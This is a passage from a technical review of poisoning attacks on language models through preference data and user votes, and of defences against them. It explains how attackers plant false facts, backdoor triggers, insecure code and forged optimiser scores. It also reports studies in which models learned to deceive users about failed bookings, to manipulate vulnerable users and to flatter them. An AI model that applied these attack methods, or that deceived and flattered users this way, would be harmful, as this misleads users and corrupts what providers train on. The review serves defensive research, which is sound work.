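Both models learned the poisoned preference almost perfectly but carried only part of it into their own writing. Wu and colleagues suggest that this happens because DPO compares two responses and does not directly maximise the probability of the chosen one. Suppose β is 0.1, and that training changes the log-probability of the chosen response from −100 to −105 and that of the rejected one from −98 to −128. The margin is then

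m = 0.1 × [(−105 + 100) − (−128 + 98)] = 0.1 × (−5 + 30) = 2.5

The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.08, and the model now ranks the poisoned response above the alternative. But the poisoned response is about 150 times less likely than before training, and the model may write neither.

Another possibility is that the models memorised the training pairs. The researchers measured preferences on those pairs and behaviour on new prompts, so both the prompts and the task (preferring a response versus writing one) changed between the two measurements. Measuring preferences on new pairs would separate the effects of these two changes.

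In supervised fine-tuning with the same trigger and poisoning ratio, the attack succeeded in more than 99% of trials. But that task required a one-word sentiment label, which is easier to corrupt than an opinion in free text, and the models were different. The contrast with Pathmanathan and colleagues is uncertain for similar reasons. Wu and colleagues also ran each configuration only once. The poisoned models scored higher for helpfulness than before DPO, by 1 point for Pythia and 18.3 for Qwen, so even a partly successful attack can look like an improvement.

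### Share or absolute number

Most of these studies report a poisoning ratio. If success depends on the ratio, an attacker needs ten times as many poisoned pairs when the dataset is ten times as large. If it depends on the absolute number, larger datasets offer no protection and may be easier to poison because they draw on more sources.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested poisoning during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from ordinary text. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than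 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

The researchers found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answered in German after a trigger in over 80% of trials once the data contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. According to the curve they fitted, the number of poisoned examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size.

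The number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant only if the training method stays the same. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering a learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number needed from 20 to 90. In tests on Llama 3.1, poison concentrated at the start of fine-tuning mostly failed, because later clean examples removed its effect. Further training on 100 examples that taught the opposite behaviour also cut the attack's success rate to below 30% for two poisoned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Souly and colleagues did not show a backdoor that lasts from pretraining to a finished product.

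The experiments behind the 250-document figure also did not test preference pairs, so the figure does not establish how many flipped labels an attacker needs. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the attacker's text. In RLHF, a poisoned pair changes only a score, and the language model must then find the rewarded behaviour itself. In DPO, the model learns a comparison, which may carry over only in part, as in the test by Wu and colleagues.

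Rando and Tramèr had reached the opposite conclusion for RLHF, that the poisoning ratio matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. With a 3% ratio, the attack failed after one pass of PPO through the data. It worked after two passes, but less well than after one pass at 5%, even though two passes at 3% present more poisoned prompts (about 2,550, compared with 2,130). This is weak evidence, because the second pass repeats the same prompts instead of adding new ones. The dataset was also the same size in every run, so a higher ratio always meant more distinct poisoned pairs.

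Both conclusions may hold, for attackers with different goals. In the calculation for flipped pairs, the honest labels keep the model at σ(m) = 1 − f, which depends only on the share of pairs flipped. This should apply to attackers who want to change behaviour on ordinary prompts, such as the length of answers. The bounds from Nika and colleagues, which assume an attacker who has to control the model's behaviour everywhere, also depend on the amount of clean data. When a rare trigger separates the attacker's examples from the honest ones, clean data does little to counteract them, and the absolute number of poisoned examples should matter more. Souly and colleagues tested only attacks of this kind. The number also mattered most when Hillel and colleagues used ratings to spread false financial news, which fits this explanation if the clean data contained little about the same events.

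This explanation is untested for preference pairs. A direct test would keep the number of poisoned pairs at 200 while increasing the clean pairs from 2,000 to 200,000, with and without a trigger, and measure what the final model writes.

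## Poisoning through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, 2024–2026

Many chatbot users can vote on a model's answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, although they cannot write or relabel preference pairs as a malicious annotator can. Providers want these votes because they are free and plentiful. People also upvote flattery and pleasant falsehoods, so votes can distort a model without any attacker. A tester needs to know how far honest votes can shift a model before attributing a change to sabotage.

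### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small model already tuned for safety, on votes from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked to the users, the users voted on its answers, and the researchers retrained it on the votes. The researchers set up four kinds of conversation in which a harmful answer could earn a better vote than a good one.

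| Conversation | What earned a good vote | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | No mention of the failure | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
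| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in a similar way.

A model would be expected to learn what every user rewards, so a more informative test had only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while still giving the others appropriate advice. It could tell them apart by the background information in the conversation, which described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect remained when these descriptions were no longer explicit.

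The calculation for flipped preference labels helps explain this. The harmful votes came from 2% of all users, but these were nearly all the users of one recognisable kind, so honest votes from other users did little to counteract them. The same could be true of an attacker's votes. Williams and colleagues suggest that a user could deliberately train a chatbot to behave harmfully only with that user's own profile, for example through its memory function, though they did not test this.

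Standard tests for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and toxic language often showed no change in the harmful models. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training set, improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations with harmful answers before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about its success and learned to steer users away from booking instead.

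All the votes in this study came from simulated users, and the researchers chose what those users would reward. They concede that such votes do not represent real feedback in every setting. The results show how training on such votes can affect a model, but they don't show how many real people would vote this way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

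OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

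Changing the weights can have this effect even if no vote changes and nobody cheats. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user votes, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 80% and 20%, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.58. With equal weights, the flattering one scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65.

OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and votes of the same kind had helped to train the model. If users tend to upvote flattery, they will do so in the trial too. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well.

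The episode is better documented than Tay because OpenAI confirmed that it had used the votes in training. How much they contributed is uncertain, since the update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. This was not feedback poisoning, since OpenAI describes no attacker, but it shows that a widely used product trained on these votes, which is the access an attacker needs.

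### How KTO learns from a single vote

DPO needs pairs of responses, but a thumbs-up concerns only one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation for single votes. Williams and colleagues used it for their simulated users. For each response, the training program calculates how much more or less likely the response has become since training began:

r = ln(p(response) / p_ref(response))

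As in DPO, p_ref is the probability under a fixed reference copy. The program also estimates z, which measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from that copy. With the default settings, the loss is

thumbs-up: loss = 1 − σ(β × (r − z))

thumbs-down: loss = 1 − σ(β × (z − r))

Before training, r and z are both 0, so every vote has a loss of 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises r to 20 while z stays at 0. The loss on a thumbs-up for that response falls to 0.12, and the loss on a thumbs-down rises to 0.88. General drift in the model raises z as well as r, so subtracting z prevents indiscriminate changes from lowering the loss.

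A vote pushes r with strength β × σ × (1 − σ). The product σ × (1 − σ) is 0.25 at the start and falls to about 0.10 once r has moved 20 units in either direction. KTO therefore gives less weight to a vote that strongly contradicts what the model has learned, whereas DPO gives such a label more weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider KTO's weighting useful with noisy feedback, because a vote that conflicts with the rest may be a mistake. The weighting offers little protection against a new false claim, because every vote has full weight at the start of training.

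### Why the attacker asks for a coin flip

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* has to get the model to write a falsehood before upvoting it. Suppose the model chooses between a true and a false sentence and writes the false one with probability p = σ(s), where s is the model's internal score for the false sentence minus its score for the true one.

The false sentence turns up in a share p of attempts. When it does, an upvote pushes the model to raise ln p. The slope of ln p with respect to s is 1 − p, so a sentence that is already almost certain gives the training program little to change. Multiplying the two factors gives the average signal per attempt:

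expected signal ∝ p × (1 − p)

This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at both p = 0.99 and p = 0.01. At p = 0.01, it is small because the attacker rarely gets anything to upvote. Collecting 200 upvoted falsehoods would take about 400 attempts at p = 0.5 and 20,000 at p = 0.01. If the attacker also downvotes the true sentence whenever it appears, the expected signal doubles and the best value of p is still 0.5.

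Hillel and colleagues give a similar explanation in words. They want a prompt that resembles the target question and makes the model give the false answer fairly often, but not every time. The last two conditions correspond to p and 1 − p. They add that the attack maximises the gradient by choosing prompts for which r is near zero. This cannot explain the coin flip's advantage, because r is zero for every response before training, however certain the model is. The advantage comes from the model's uncertainty between two sentences.

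The coin does not have to be fair. In the researchers' trials, GPT-5 gave the false sentence 43% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 47%. Zephyr 7B, their main test model, included it in 68% of its responses, sometimes with other text around it. Even at 68%, p × (1 − p) is 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25.

The formula applies only to the coin-flip prompt, so it does not explain why a model that learned to favour one side of a coin flip would later say that wags exist when nobody mentions a coin. Hillel and colleagues tried to strengthen the connection between the coin flip and the later answer by adding the target question, "What is a Wag?", to the end of the attack prompt.

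### Two-choice questions and open answers

The main experiments took their 1,800 clean training examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, to represent feedback from ordinary users. The researchers appear to have assembled the poisoned examples from prepared sentences and assigned the votes by rule, after checking separately that models would write such sentences. Each training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor, so other testers can repeat the experiment with little computing power.

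The table shows how often the attacker's answer appeared after training. The last two rows are for comparison, one with an attacker who could write the responses himself and the other with DPO instead of KTO.

| What the attacker tried to teach | Two-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wags exist, coin flip only | 51% | Earlier answers returned |
| Wags exist, coin flip and question | 65% | Earlier answers returned |
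| False financial news | 80.7% | Earlier answers returned |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |
| False claims written by the attacker | 97% | 93% |
| Wags exist, with DPO | 11% | 5% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false financial news in 34% of cases. Random guessing between two answers would pick the false one 50% of the time. The wag claim's rise from 5% to 51% therefore shows that the model stopped favoring the true answer, but not that it came to favor the false one. The 65% result is better evidence of that because it is further above chance.

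The 97% and 93% results show that preference tuning can teach a model new false facts, not just a style or tone. They also fit the account above, because an attacker who writes the responses has two advantages over an ordinary user. The attacker does not have to wait for a rare falsehood to appear, so the factor p drops out, and can attach the falsehood to the plain question, so it does not have to carry over from a coin-flip prompt.

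To make the code insecure, the attacker taught the model to add one setting that stops a program from checking whether it has reached the genuine website. Somebody on the same network could then impersonate the site and read or alter the traffic. The code still works, so a programmer may not notice the fault. In the paper's examples, the attack prompt and the test prompt name the same web address, which belongs to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, so the 60% figure is weak evidence that the model would write insecure code for other sites. Hillel and colleagues also do not say how often the model wrote the insecure version in open answers before the attack, so it is unclear how much of the 60% the votes caused.

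### Why the false facts mostly failed in open answers

Like the wag claim, the false financial news failed to appear in open answers. With KTO, the wag claim appeared in them only in the preliminary run, where the attacker supplied half of the training examples. An attack that requires half of all the feedback is a much smaller threat than one that requires a tenth.

Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to teach it a new concept. A simple calculation supports this. If we treat the two-choice percentages as probabilities, a rise from 5% to 65% multiplies the odds of the false answer by about 35. If the model would write the falsehood in one open answer out of 10,000, the same multiplication raises that to about 35 in 10,000, or 0.35%. If the model already writes insecure code 5% of the time, the same multiplication raises that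 to 65%. The starting probabilities for the open answers are invented, but the example shows that the same change can look large in a two-choice test and hardly show in ordinary use.

More poisoned examples might overcome this, as the researchers expect, but one preliminary run is weak evidence. A tester who wants to know what users will read should therefore ask open questions and use the two-choice test only as an early warning.

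### The much weaker result with DPO

In Hillel and colleagues' figures, DPO had a far smaller effect than KTO, although they describe the two as comparable. The false claim appeared in 11% of two-choice answers with DPO and in 51% or 65% with KTO. It is unclear from their wording whether 11% is the final rate or the increase over the untrained model, but the gap is large either way.

At the start of training, a DPO pair pushes each of its two responses about twice as hard as a KTO vote does, so the loss functions do not explain the gap. The training settings are a more likely cause. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the best learning rate, the size of each training step, was usually 2 to 10 times higher for KTO than for DPO. Hillel and colleagues matched the two methods' settings as closely as they could, which may have suited one method better than the other. The experiment therefore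 does not show that a provider would be safer with DPO. The DPO test was also less realistic, because a user with only a thumbs-up button cannot supply the pairs that DPO requires.

### The distance from the laboratory to a deployed service

In the paper's abstract, revised for the ICLR 2026 conference, Hillel and colleagues claim more than these results support when they write that "a single unprivileged user can induce persistent, system-wide changes to model behavior". They trained each model on one fixed dataset and did not retrain it on later, clean feedback, so they did not test whether the changes would persist through a provider's next update. The claim that a single user is enough also assumes that the provider accepts hundreds of similar votes from one account.

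The largest test of dilution used false financial news. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news in 73% of two-choice questions. This is evidence that a small share of poisoned examples can be enough, but a large service could collect far more feedback than this test used. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew its update. A provider may train on only a small selection of users' votes, which might not include any of the attacker's.

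Hillel and colleagues did not attack a deployed service. They asked GPT-5 to flip coins, but they did not train it or measure any change in it. They say they contacted major providers about the weakness, and they report no case of a commercial chatbot picking up a false fact this way. OpenAI's GPT-4o update is not such a case either. Votes from many people probably helped shift the model's general manner, which is different from a few hundred votes planting one chosen claim.

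### Attacks through the prompts that users supply

An attacker may not need the voting buttons if a provider also trains on users' prompts. Chen, Guo and colleagues studied this route in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (2024). According to a summary in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), poisoning about 1% of the feedback doubled the toxicity of a model's output when trigger words appeared. The summary doesn't give the starting level, and a rise from 1% to 2% would matter much less than one from 20% to 40%. This attack relies on trigger words, so it is closer to a backdoor than to the wag experiment, whose test questions contained no special word.

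Zhao and colleagues themselves attacked a system that learns without changing any model weights. Many chatbots have a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. A prompt optimiser improves these instructions automatically:

1. The chatbot answers a batch of user prompts under the current instructions.
2. A scoring program rates the answers, for example for helpfulness.
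3. A second language model reads the prompts, answers and scores, and writes new instructions that should earn higher scores.

This carries a risk similar to that of data poisoning, because false feedback in one round changes how the chatbot treats every user in the next. It does not meet a strict definition of data poisoning, because no model trains on the data.

In the 2026 version of the study, Zhao and colleagues started from the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" and ran the optimiser for 50 rounds of ten prompts each. They used GPT-4.1 as both the chatbot and the optimiser. After each round, they measured how often the chatbot complied with 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set.

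The simplest attack on the feedback replaces the helpfulness score with a harmfulness score, as someone who had broken into an outside scoring service could do. An ordinary user cannot do that, but can forge a score by ending a prompt with text that imitates the optimiser's feedback format. The user puts a 10 after requests likely to produce a harmful answer and a 0 after the others, and the optimiser may treat the forged number as a real rating.

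| Attack | Score in use | Harmful answers at the start | Highest rate in any round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts only | Helpfulness | 7% | 5% |
| Harmful prompts only | Correctness | 8% | 27% |
| Attacker replaces the score | Harmfulness | 7% | 54% |
| Attacker replaces the score, GPT-5.1 | Harmfulness | 1% | 24% |
| Forged scores | Helpfulness | 7% | 30% |
| Forged scores | Correctness | 8% | 56% |
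| Forged scores, 10% of prompts from HarmBench | Helpfulness | 8% | 18% |
| Forged scores, with prompt boundaries marked | Helpfulness | 7% | 15% |

Harmful prompts alone did no damage when the optimiser used the helpfulness score. After the first batch, it wrote instructions to refuse such requests. With a correctness score, which probably gives less weight to safety, the rate of harmful answers rose to 27% without any false feedback. The developer's choice of score therefore mattered almost as much as the false feedback, and the two together had the largest effect.

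The row with 10% harmful prompts looks closest to real use, but it lacks a proper control. Zhao and colleagues compare it with the run in the first row, where every prompt was harmful and the optimiser responded by tightening the instructions. With mostly harmless prompts, the optimiser might have tightened them less even without forged scores. A run with the same mixture and no forged scores would show how much of the rise to 18% came from the attack.

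The researchers ran each experiment only once, so small differences in the table mean little. They report the worst of the 50 rounds. This is sensible because a developer might stop at any round, but it overstates the harm from a typical one. The defence in the last row puts markers around each user's prompt to show the optimiser where the prompt ends and the genuine score begins. It halved the highest rate of harmful answers, but left it at about twice the starting level.

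This kind of poisoning is easier to inspect than a change in model weights because it produces text that a person can read. When the attacker replaced the score, the worst instructions were to ignore the chatbot's internal safety protocols, which a reviewer would probably notice. The forged scores led to milder instructions, such as one to minimise refusals, that a developer might have written on purpose. If somebody finds the fault, the developer can restore the old instructions without retraining the model.

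## Limiting what poisoned feedback can do, 2008–2026

*LLM Hypnosis* showed measurable effects from only hundreds of poisoned examples, even among many more clean ones, so large amounts of honest feedback do not reliably dilute an attack. A provider therefore has to limit what attackers can submit, what reaches training and how much that feedback can change the model. It also needs a way to find and undo any remaining damage.

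### Account checks and rate limits

A cap on ratings does not identify false ones, but it forces the attacker to use more accounts. Suppose an attack needs n poisoned examples in the training set. If the provider accepts at most c ratings per account and trains on a random share q of them, the attacker needs about

accounts = n / (c × q)

In the earlier example, an attacker who needed 200 ratings, with a cap of five per account, had to control 40 accounts. If the provider uses only 1% of the ratings, the attacker needs 4,000 accounts. Somebody who can buy thousands of accounts cheaply can still get past the cap, so the cap works only together with checks on new accounts.

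OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends version control and restricted access for human-feedback datasets, and monitoring for suspicious changes, such as edits made outside office hours. These measures help against someone who breaks into the stored data. They don't stop false votes, because the attacker submits them through the same feedback button as other users. An integrity check confirms only that the votes have not changed since they arrived.

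### Duplicate and content filters

The coin-flip prompts in the wag experiment resemble one another, so a filter for near-duplicates might catch them, but an attacker could have a language model reword each prompt. Williams and colleagues had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but such a filter could miss a plausible falsehood about an obscure subject because it may not look harmful.

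Shi and colleagues name COBRA, fDPO and InfoRM as methods that filter preference data using rules of thumb or several models. They also cite a 2024 attack that got past conventional defences by flipping only 0.3% of the labels. They judge that most research on poisoned preferences demonstrates weaknesses and does not systematically explore detection or repair.

### Reject on negative impact

Nelson and colleagues proposed judging each message by what it does to the spam filter. Their defence, "reject on negative impact", works as follows:

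1. Draw 20 messages from the existing mail as a small training set and 50 as a validation set.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Compare how many validation messages the two filters classify correctly.
4. Repeat this for five random draws and average the difference. Reject the new message if it makes the results significantly worse.

The small training set magnifies the effect of the new message, which is one of 21 instead of one of thousands.

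The researchers tried this on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in the validation set, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. Any threshold between these two numbers catches all the attack messages and rejects none of the ordinary spam.

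Nelson and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They identified the gap after seeing the results, so they did not test a threshold fixed in advance. They found no false alarms in 120 messages, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. All 120 were spam, so the test does not show how often the defence would reject unusual but legitimate mail.

The defence fails against the focused attack because the harm is too narrow. If an attack affects a share h of legitimate mail, the expected loss in a validation set with 25 legitimate messages is at most

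25 × h

For an attack that affects one message in 1,000, this is 0.025, which is small compared with the loss of up to 4.4 from ordinary spam. A larger validation set helps only if it contains the kind of message under attack. The rival's bid in the example has not arrived yet, so no sample of past mail can include it. The company could write imitation bids as test messages, but it would first have to guess what the attacker wants to block.

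Harm can also build up over many examples. In the earlier calculation, 101 attack messages raised the spam score of the word "tender" from 0.07 to 0.84. The first message raised it only to 0.11, so testing that message against the full training set would show almost no damage. Votes on a chatbot pose the same problem, since one thumbs-up hardly changes a large model. A provider would have to test votes in groups, such as all those from one account, with a separate training run for each group.

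Nelson and colleagues also tried keeping the attack messages and adjusting the filter's thresholds. They trained the filter on half the mail, scored the other half and chose thresholds that best separated spam from legitimate mail in that second half. This should work if the attack raises all scores by similar amounts, because the messages then stay in the same order. In the experiment, the filter labelled no legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the inbox. Users would then have to sort the spam by hand. Nelson and colleagues call this defence successful in their conclusion, although they report in their results section that it failed to separate the two kinds of mail adequately.

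### Trimming preference pairs

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) limit the damage from flipped labels without trying to identify which labels were flipped. This defense matters because flipping existing labels may be a more practical attack than adding new preference pairs. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), theory by Nika and colleagues shows that an attacker who adds pairs may need a large number of them.

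The method assumes a simplified model whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. Let v be the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses, and m the DPO margin. The gradient of the loss is

correct label: β × (σ(m) − 1) × v

flipped label: β × σ(m) × v

The flip therefore shifts the gradient by βv, whatever the model has learned so far. A provider can calculate the size of this shift for every pair before training, without knowing which labels are false.

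Yang and colleagues remove the K pairs with the largest possible shifts, where K is the most flips the provider expects. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. If N is the total number of pairs and δ is the largest shift among those that remain, the surviving flips can change the average gradient by at most

K × δ / (N − K)

Removing honest pairs also moves the model away from what it would have learned on clean data, so the full guarantee includes a second term to account for this.

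In the main experiment, the researchers flipped 30% of the labels in 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far the trained model's probabilities differed from those of a model trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest shifts, trimming cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. This result makes the defence look more effective than it is, because the attack concentrated on the same pairs that the defence removes.

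The benefit was much smaller against an attacker with a specific target. Ordinary DPO with a penalty for moving far from the starting model ended at a distance of 0.1296, and adding trimming reduced this by 9.3%, to 0.1176. In tests on three datasets, the versions with trimming and the penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. With fewer flips, the defence could do more damage than the attack. A provider that expects poisoning ratios of 1% or less therefore has little reason to adopt it on this evidence. The guarantee also fails if the provider sets K too low, and it does not cover the neural networks behind chatbots.

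### Deep partition aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, give a guarantee that works with neural networks. It has much in common with their strip voting for patches, but divides the training data instead of the picture:

1. Assign each training example to one of k groups by a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
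3. Let all k models classify the new input, and return the label with the most votes.

Adding or removing one example changes one group, so it can change at most one model's vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The result is therefore safe against r changes if

2 × r < votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up

If the leading label has 60 votes and the runner-up has 40, nine changes still leave the leader ahead by at least 51 to 49. Ten could produce a tie, which the system breaks using a fixed order of labels, so the result is secure against nine or ten changes, depending on that order. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one group and may add the new one to another.

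The table shows how many examples can be added or removed while the system still guarantees the correct answer on half of the test pictures.

| Training pictures | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 everyday objects) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
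| German road signs (39,209) | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German road signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

More models allow a larger lead, but each one trains on fewer pictures and makes more mistakes. Digits are easy enough to learn from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, the best setting withstands changes to only 0.018% of the training set.

The guarantee is much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the pictures, and only the labels have to stay in separate groups. On CIFAR-10, this version withstood 392 flipped labels with an accuracy of 89.0%. It could suit feedback from annotators who only choose between responses that the provider supplies, but not ordinary chatbot feedback, where the attacker also writes the prompts.

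*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting is close to the best possible defence of its kind if the paper's conjecture holds and each model learns from as little data as possible. Larger guarantees would then have to come mainly from models that need fewer examples.

### Counting accounts instead of examples

A provider could group data by account, so that everything from one account goes to the same model. The same proof then applies to accounts. A 60-to-40 vote among the models would withstand nine or ten malicious accounts, whether each submitted one rating or 10,000. An account that altered its earlier ratings would still affect only one model.

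The 40 accounts in the rate-limit example could affect up to 40 of the 100 models, far more than the guarantee allows. With 1,000 models and a lead of 600 to 400, the vote would withstand about 100 accounts, but each model would have only a tenth as much data. Fake accounts are therefore the main remaining risk, and the guarantee's usefulness depends on how well the provider checks who can open an account.

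Voting is also harder to apply to chatbots, because 100 separate models will rarely write the same sentence. The models could instead vote on which of two responses is better, replacing a single reward model. That would protect individual comparisons, but the proof would not cover a language model later trained on thousands of them. Levine and Feizi tested their method only on image classifiers.

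### A certificate against an attacker who adapts

Partition voting compares one clean dataset with one poisoned version of it. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) study a learner that updates after each new example and an attacker who watches every update and uses it to choose his next example. Each example comes from the attacker with a fixed probability ε.

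A simplified case shows how a proof can cover every possible strategy. Suppose a system estimates an average whose true value is 0. After each new value z, it changes its estimate θ to

θ′ = (1 − η) × θ + η × z

Here η sets the size of the step. The attacker cannot submit a value above r, and he wants to keep θ as high as possible over time. Honest values average 0, so the expected value of z is at most εr. This gives

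θ + (E[θ′] − θ) / η ≤ ε × r

The changes in θ add up to its last value minus its first, so their average shrinks towards zero over many steps. The long-run average of θ is therefore at most εr. If 5% of values come from the attacker and r is 10, he can shift the estimate by at most 0.5 on average, however he reacts.

Bose and colleagues extend this to other learners. In place of θ they put the loss L(θ) that the attacker wants to raise, and in place of θ/η they allow any function λ:

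average loss ≤ maximum over θ and z of [L(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)]

Every choice of λ gives a valid limit, and a program searches for a value that makes the limit low. The researchers then choose the learner's settings, such as the step size, to balance ordinary accuracy against this limit.

They tested the certificate on linear classifiers that distinguish two kinds of picture, with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned. None of their three types of attack did more damage than the certified limit. They also applied the certificate to reward learning on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored responses for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The published curves show that poorly chosen settings left the reward model vulnerable and that settings with a lower certified limit were more robust.

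This reward model is far simpler than those behind commercial chatbots. The researchers used BERT, an older language model, to turn each prompt and response into a list of numbers, which they reduced to 30 features. The learner adjusted only the weights on these features, while a modern reward model can have billions of weights. The experiment also did not use the reward model to train a language model. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work. A version for deep networks would still need a reliable upper limit on ε, which again depends on checking accounts.

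### Results on preferences and ratings

Researchers have tested few of these defences against the attacks that concern a chatbot provider. The table includes one defence from the previous section, the markers that Zhao and colleagues put around user prompts.

| Defence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reject on negative impact | Spam filter, dictionary and focused attacks | Caught 100% of dictionary messages; could not pick out focused ones |
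| Trimmed DPO | 30% of preference labels flipped, simplified model | Distance from clean model fell from 0.155 to 0.018, or from 0.1296 to 0.1176 with a targeted attack |
| Partition voting | Image classifiers | Guarantee against 4 to 509 changes; no preference test |
| Certificate in Bose and colleagues | Helpfulness and correctness scores, linear reward model | Upper limit on damage, published as curves |
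| Markers around prompts | Forged ratings in a prompt optimiser | Highest rate of harmful answers fell from 30% to 15% |

Only trimmed DPO has exact figures against flipped preference labels, and those figures measure probabilities in a small model, not what a chatbot writes. None of these studies tested rate limits, duplicate filters, staged release or rollback against poisoned votes, so a provider that relies on these safeguards has to measure their effect itself.

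### Benchmark scores and targeted checks

A general benchmark measures a model's average performance over many subjects. If an attack affects a share h of the questions, it can lower the score by at most h. An attack that corrupts every answer on a subject that makes up one in 1,000 questions lowers the score by at most 0.1 percentage points, and retraining changes enough other answers to hide the drop. No general benchmark includes questions about an invented animal, so h is zero for the wag attack.

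A model's score can even rise after poisoning, as the helpfulness scores of Wu and colleagues' poisoned models did. A stable or rising score shows that a model has kept its general abilities, but it is almost no help in detecting whether someone has planted a particular claim or trigger.

Testers can look for narrow changes by using the new feedback to choose their questions. They might draw prompts from it at random, identify the subjects and compare the old and new models' answers. If a share p of the feedback is poisoned, the chance that at least one of n prompts leads to the attacker's subject is

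1 − (1 − p)^n

With 50 prompts, the chance that the false answer appears at least once is 99.5% if p is 10%, but only 5% if p is 0.1%. At 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance. They also have to recognise the false answer, which in the wag experiment appeared mostly in two-choice questions, not open ones.

OWASP recommends testing with adversarial scenarios before a model goes into service, and having different people write, review and deploy changes to feedback data and reward functions. It reports no measurements of how many attacks these measures would stop. A curated set of known attacks, like the one Bursztein recommends, can reveal only harm that somebody thought to include, as was true of the validation mail in the spam experiment.

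### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the provider gives the new model to a small share of users first. This limits how many people a poisoned model can reach, though 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would still have been 5 million people. A staged release reveals a narrow attack only if one of these users asks about the affected subject, notices the error and reports it. Votes alone are a poor warning sign, as OpenAI found when early users seemed to like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

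OWASP advises using deployment tools that can restore an earlier version of a model. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours, which shows that a large provider can replace a model quickly once it knows something is wrong. A planted falsehood might go unnoticed for months, and by then several later versions may contain it. The provider has to know which feedback went into each version to find the last clean one.

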